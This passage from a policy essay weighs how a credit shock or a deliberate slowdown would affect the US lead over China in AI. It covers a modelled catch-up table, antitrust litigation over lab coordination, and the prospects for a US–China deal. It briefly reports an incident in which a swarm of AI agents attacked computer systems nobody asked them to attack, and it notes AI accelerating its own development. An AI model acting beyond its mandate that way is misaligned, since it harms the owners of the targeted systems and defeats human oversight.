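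Existing promises would do little to prevent this. In late September 2026, Nvidia and five AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. According to Gan's paper on racing laboratories, the accord has no penalties and sets no limit on speed.

A shock that drove some laboratories out of business could make the rest safer. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. In the model, each firm spends a larger share on speed when there are more firms. The effect of a smaller budget depends on how many firms remain. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three authors work, explains that when there are only a few firms, extra resources can improve safety because firms can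 afford both speed and safety. The frontier has only a few laboratories, so cutting all their budgets might make them less safe, even as the loss of one or two competitors made them safer.

### Governments joining the race

A rescue could turn a race between companies into one between governments. If the US government bought large stakes in the leading laboratories, it could make them cooperate, which would remove much of the domestic competition. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a public project that puts safety first can also lead private competitors to be more careful.

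But a government is likely to dislike a Chinese victory far more than a company would. With a lead of 0.2, raising enmity from 0.3 to 0.8 reduces the safety the leader can maintain from 0.67 to 0.25. US enmity would rise just as the US lead was shrinking.

An American state program would also give Beijing much better evidence of a race than it has now. Rendall and colleagues think the fear of a rival gaining a decisive advantage could lead to war, though they doubt that either country would attack a nuclear-armed rival over a technology that still seemed harmless. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and they add that a race would make a crisis over the island more likely to end in war.

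## What does the prospect of a shock do to the case for slowing down?

A credit shock might slow American AI without anyone choosing to slow it. That prospect complicates the usual argument against slowing AI, which is that China would carry on and overtake the United States.

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the whole industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that over the summer AI had begun to speed up its own development (recursive self-improvement). The second is that a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, in what he calls the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident. He thinks "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger, if laboratories spent the time on alignment, the work of making models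 do what people intend.

His plan has three steps. Laboratories would give outside evaluators the same access employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would then try to reach an agreement with China. The leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

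### The argument that slowing helps China

The case against him rests on three premises:

1. China will not slow down, whatever the United States does.
2. An American slowdown would therefore use up the American lead.
3. Losing the lead would be worse than the dangers of building AI quickly.

Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said in September that a moratorium would make the United States lose its competitive edge over China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted laboratories held accountable but thought it important to stay ahead. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, quotes both men from Reuters reports. Leavy (2026) makes the argument more bluntly in the title *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

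Amodei accepts much of this. In November he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" and called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable." In December he said he would support a verifiable pause that included China, according to *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026). He doubts that such a pause would last. *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that he prefers measures like national regulation, chip export controls and limits on distillation. So Amodei, the best-known supporter of slowing down, and his critics mostly disagree about how far the United States can slow down before China catches up.

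### Would China slow down too?

In late September, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, and to call the technology "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The two countries also planned a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

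Within a week, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). In November he rejected global AI regulation, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

That doesn't show that China would accept limits. Xi's call commits him to very little, and a country that is behind has an obvious reason to favor rules that hold back the country ahead. But it weakens the assumption that China would refuse, since the more public refusals this autumn came from Washington.

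China's commerce ministry also attacked Amodei's version of restraint, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. His essay urged Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking machines out of China, stop smugglers, and limit Chinese use of data centers abroad. The Chinese experts whom Qi interviewed for the state newspaper Global Times thought both American camps wanted to contain China. An offer to slow down together while one side keeps nearly all the chips must look to Beijing much like a request to stay behind.

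### How much time can a lead buy?

People who favor slowing down can reply that a lead improves safety only if the leader uses it to slow down. A laboratory that is six months ahead can pause for a while to test and repair its models and still be first.

The table uses the catch-up model described earlier to give rough estimates of how long the United States could stop, or work at half speed, before China drew level. The main case assumes that China starts six months behind, that a third of its progress comes from following American laboratories, and that the rest continues at its present pace. The two smaller US leads in the table are the earlier estimates for the end of a two-year crunch, with and without laboratories moving chips into training.

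| American lead at the start | Time until China draws level if the US stops | If the US goes at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 7 months | 20 months |
| 4.2 months | 5 months | 16 months |
| 2.5 months | 3 months | 11 months |

Amodei wants at least an extra year. If the critical level is a year away at the normal pace, American laboratories would have to work at half speed for two years to gain the extra year, and on these assumptions China would catch up about four months before the two years ended. His claim that the United States can pace itself without losing its lead therefore depends heavily on slowing China as well. If chip controls cut the progress China makes through its own work by a quarter, the United States would still be about a month and a half ahead after two years.

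That makes his plan more coherent than critics like Leavy acknowledge, but it also explains why Beijing dislikes the plan. The chip controls that protect the lead during a slowdown make China less likely to cooperate.

### Is losing the lead worse than haste?

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated." He asks which abilities China would lead in, by how much, and how a slightly better model would produce military domination when factories, energy, minerals and alliances also matter. If AI became powerful enough to make those irrelevant, he sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control it.

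This is a good objection to the idea that any Chinese lead would be a disaster, though it is weaker if the lead is large and in something like hacking. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes a similar criticism of Amodei's optimism, complaining that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

The two dangers can at least be compared numerically. Suppose there is a 10% chance that hurried development ends in catastrophe, and slowing by five months would cut that chance by a third, or about 3.3 percentage points. If a Chinese lead would be a quarter as bad as a catastrophe, slowing is worthwhile unless it raises the chance of a Chinese lead by more than about 13 points. If a Chinese lead would be half as bad, the limit is about 7 points.

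Other numbers are possible, and someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 1% will get a limit a tenth as high.

These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. In this calculation, if a credit shock narrowed the US lead, the same slowdown would raise the chance of a Chinese lead by more.

### If the margin has already gone

Opponents of slowing down can therefore argue that a shock would already have used up the part of the US lead that supporters want to use. After a two-year credit crunch, a three-month delay for extra testing could let China catch up.

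This argument is strong if the crunch is that severe, but much weaker if the shock is milder. If bond markets closed to the hyperscalers for a year, the lead would still be 5.1 to 5.6 months by the earlier estimates. A government willing to give up three months of a six-month lead should not change its mind over such a small reduction.

Even after a severe credit crunch, refusing to slow down would not restore the lead. Laboratories would still be short of chips, and they could recover the lost months only by skipping precautions. That would mean accepting more danger for a lead of a few weeks, which is hard to defend unless those weeks would decide something important.

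### Would rules deepen the slump?

Opponents can also argue that a slump is the worst time for new rules. The rules would give investors who are already nervous about AI another reason to stay away, and some borrowers that might have survived would fail.

Some market evidence supports this. *AI stocks fall after CEOs unite behind calls for slowdown* (Sunil, 2026) reports that AI shares fell after Amodei's essay in September. On November 5, investors who feared limits on construction sold AI shares much more heavily. But Amodei did not withdraw his proposal between the two falls, and two weeks after the second, Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares. Either its new shareholders thought pacing would cost the company little, or they did not expect it to happen.

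The effect would depend on the rule. Amodei's second essay proposes a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Evaluators and audits cost very little compared with a data center. Speed limits could cost much more, and cloud companies might suffer most. A laboratory can cut its research spending in a few months, but the company that built its data center needs years of rent to recover its investment.

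In the wider debate, Baker has cited the Shanghai crash and Pan has criticized risky borrowing abroad, but neither man was arguing about AI safety. Neither of Amodei's two reasons for slowing in September concerned finance.

### Has the market already slowed AI down?

Supporters of slowing down can argue that if a credit shock has already slowed American AI, the country has borne the drawbacks of a slowdown and may as well use it to improve safety.

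In 2026 that would have been premature. Neoclouds struggled to borrow, but Morgan Stanley did not lower its forecast of hyperscaler investment, and laboratories kept releasing new models. *Bubble Politics*, an essay on AI investment and policy, argues that investment tracks AI progress only imperfectly, partly because nobody can invest in AI progress itself. Share prices could fall a long way while laboratories continued at nearly full speed.

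A shock might also fail to slow recursive self-improvement, which worries Amodei most. It reduces the number of new chips, but recursive self-improvement can run on chips that laboratories already have. A laboratory that could not afford more staff or hardware might hand even more of its research to AI.

Supporters of slowing down have a better argument, which is that a legal limit would sacrifice less progress after a shock. Suppose laboratories planned to make 12 months of progress next year, and a shock cuts this to nine. A legal limit of nine months would have removed three months of progress before the shock, but would remove none afterwards, at least until funding recovers. Some campaigners also see the period after a crash as their best chance to pass enforceable rules, because AI companies would have less political influence.

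An American promise to limit AI development is not very convincing if companies lack the money to expand anyway. Beijing could not easily tell whether American laboratories were holding back or had run out of money. The limit would start to constrain companies only when lenders came back, and companies would then have the money and the motive to campaign for its repeal. Congress could reduce this problem by passing the limit during the slump and making it hard to lift, or by requiring outside evaluators at any company that accepted a rescue.

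### The lawsuit over slowing down together

Laboratories that want to slow down together also face American antitrust law. Amodei wrote that certain safety conversations would need a narrow waiver from the government. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for one. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

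On September 18, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, seeking an injunction and triple damages. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes how the plaintiffs use these statements. They treat the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead as proof of intent. They have no leaked emails or secret witnesses, but say the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public."

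The plaintiffs complain that rivals who agree to improve their products more slowly give subscribers less for their money. They don't object to one company slowing down by itself, and they don't accuse the companies of inventing the danger. They also cite a July statement in which senior lab employees described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The law permits a company to slow down alone, but this pressure makes that the hardest kind of slowdown, which is the main reason for wanting an agreement.

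The plaintiffs also accept that companies may ask Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). A law like the one Amodei proposed in November would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because the companies would be obeying a limit instead of agreeing on one. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and proposes its own way to organize safety talks.

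A credit shock would make it harder for judges and the public to tell a private safety agreement between AI companies from a cartel. When customers are cutting back and chips sit idle, companies have a commercial reason, apart from safety, to agree to spend less on new models.

For now, the White House prefers voluntary promises. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms of its September accord with six companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

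### Would two strained governments agree?

I find little in the figures to suggest that a crisis would give Washington and Beijing more reason to reach a deal. Supporters of slowing down can argue that it would, because both would be short of money.

Companies pay for most of the AI buildout in both the US and China, so each government spends relatively little on it. Slowing AI would therefore do little to repair either country's finances.

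The size of the gap probably affects the case for slowing down more than the financial strain does. If both countries froze their models while China was six months behind, China would be agreeing to stay six months behind. If the gap were two and a half months, Beijing would give up less pride and Washington less of an advantage by accepting equal limits.

Beijing might still prefer to wait, hoping to catch up. But if it expected American lenders to return, it would expect the gap to widen again, so the bottom of the slump could be its best time to sign a deal. Washington would have an incentive to delay until its companies had recovered. A shock could therefore create a short period when a deal was possible, but both governments would have to judge the timing correctly, and Trump has shown little interest in a deal even while the United States is well ahead.

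### A shock and a chosen slowdown of the same size

A two-year crunch would set American laboratories back by about five months. The United States could also choose to slow down by five months, but the results would be quite different.

Voters have begun to impose another kind of slowdown. In November, voters in many places backed local limits on data centers. The federal government is pushing the other way, and Trump backed more data centers when he announced the September accord, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026).

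| | Credit shock | Chosen slowdown | Local limits on data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What slows first | Borrowers with weak credit | Frontier training | New sites, mostly from 2028 |
| Can it depend on Chinese restraint? | No | Yes | No |
| Can it protect safety research? | Only if laboratories choose to | Yes, by law or agreement | Not directly |
| When does it end? | When lenders return | When its terms say so | When local rules change |

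If China matched a chosen slowdown, the US lead would stay at six months, whereas the credit shock would cut it to about two and a half. If China refused and kept building, the United States could end the slowdown after six months, an option it would not have in a credit shock. By then it would have lost about 1.3 months of progress and about one month of its lead. A government can accept that loss once to find out how Beijing responds.

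The difference for safety research could be just as large. In the crunch, American laboratories would make 19 months of progress in 24 months. If safety research continued at its normal pace, it would gain five months on the models it is meant to protect against. But if laboratories short of cash cut safety research by about a fifth, that gain would disappear. A chosen slowdown could require laboratories to maintain their spending on safety research, and the embedded evaluators could check that they did.

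One advantage of a shock is that nobody can cheat on it. A chosen slowdown needs inspectors whom both countries trust, and Chinese laboratories have no known equivalent of the evaluators now starting work at Anthropic.

A chosen slowdown would also leave the United States with a larger lead in compute than a credit crunch would, because American companies could keep building data centers and use them to serve customers. By the earlier estimates, the United States would have about 16 times as much compute as China at the end of 2028, compared with seven times after a two-year crunch. If China broke the agreement, American laboratories could restart with that advantage. Chinese negotiators would therefore probably want limits on chips as well as on models, and Washington would have to decide how much of its lead to give up for an agreement.
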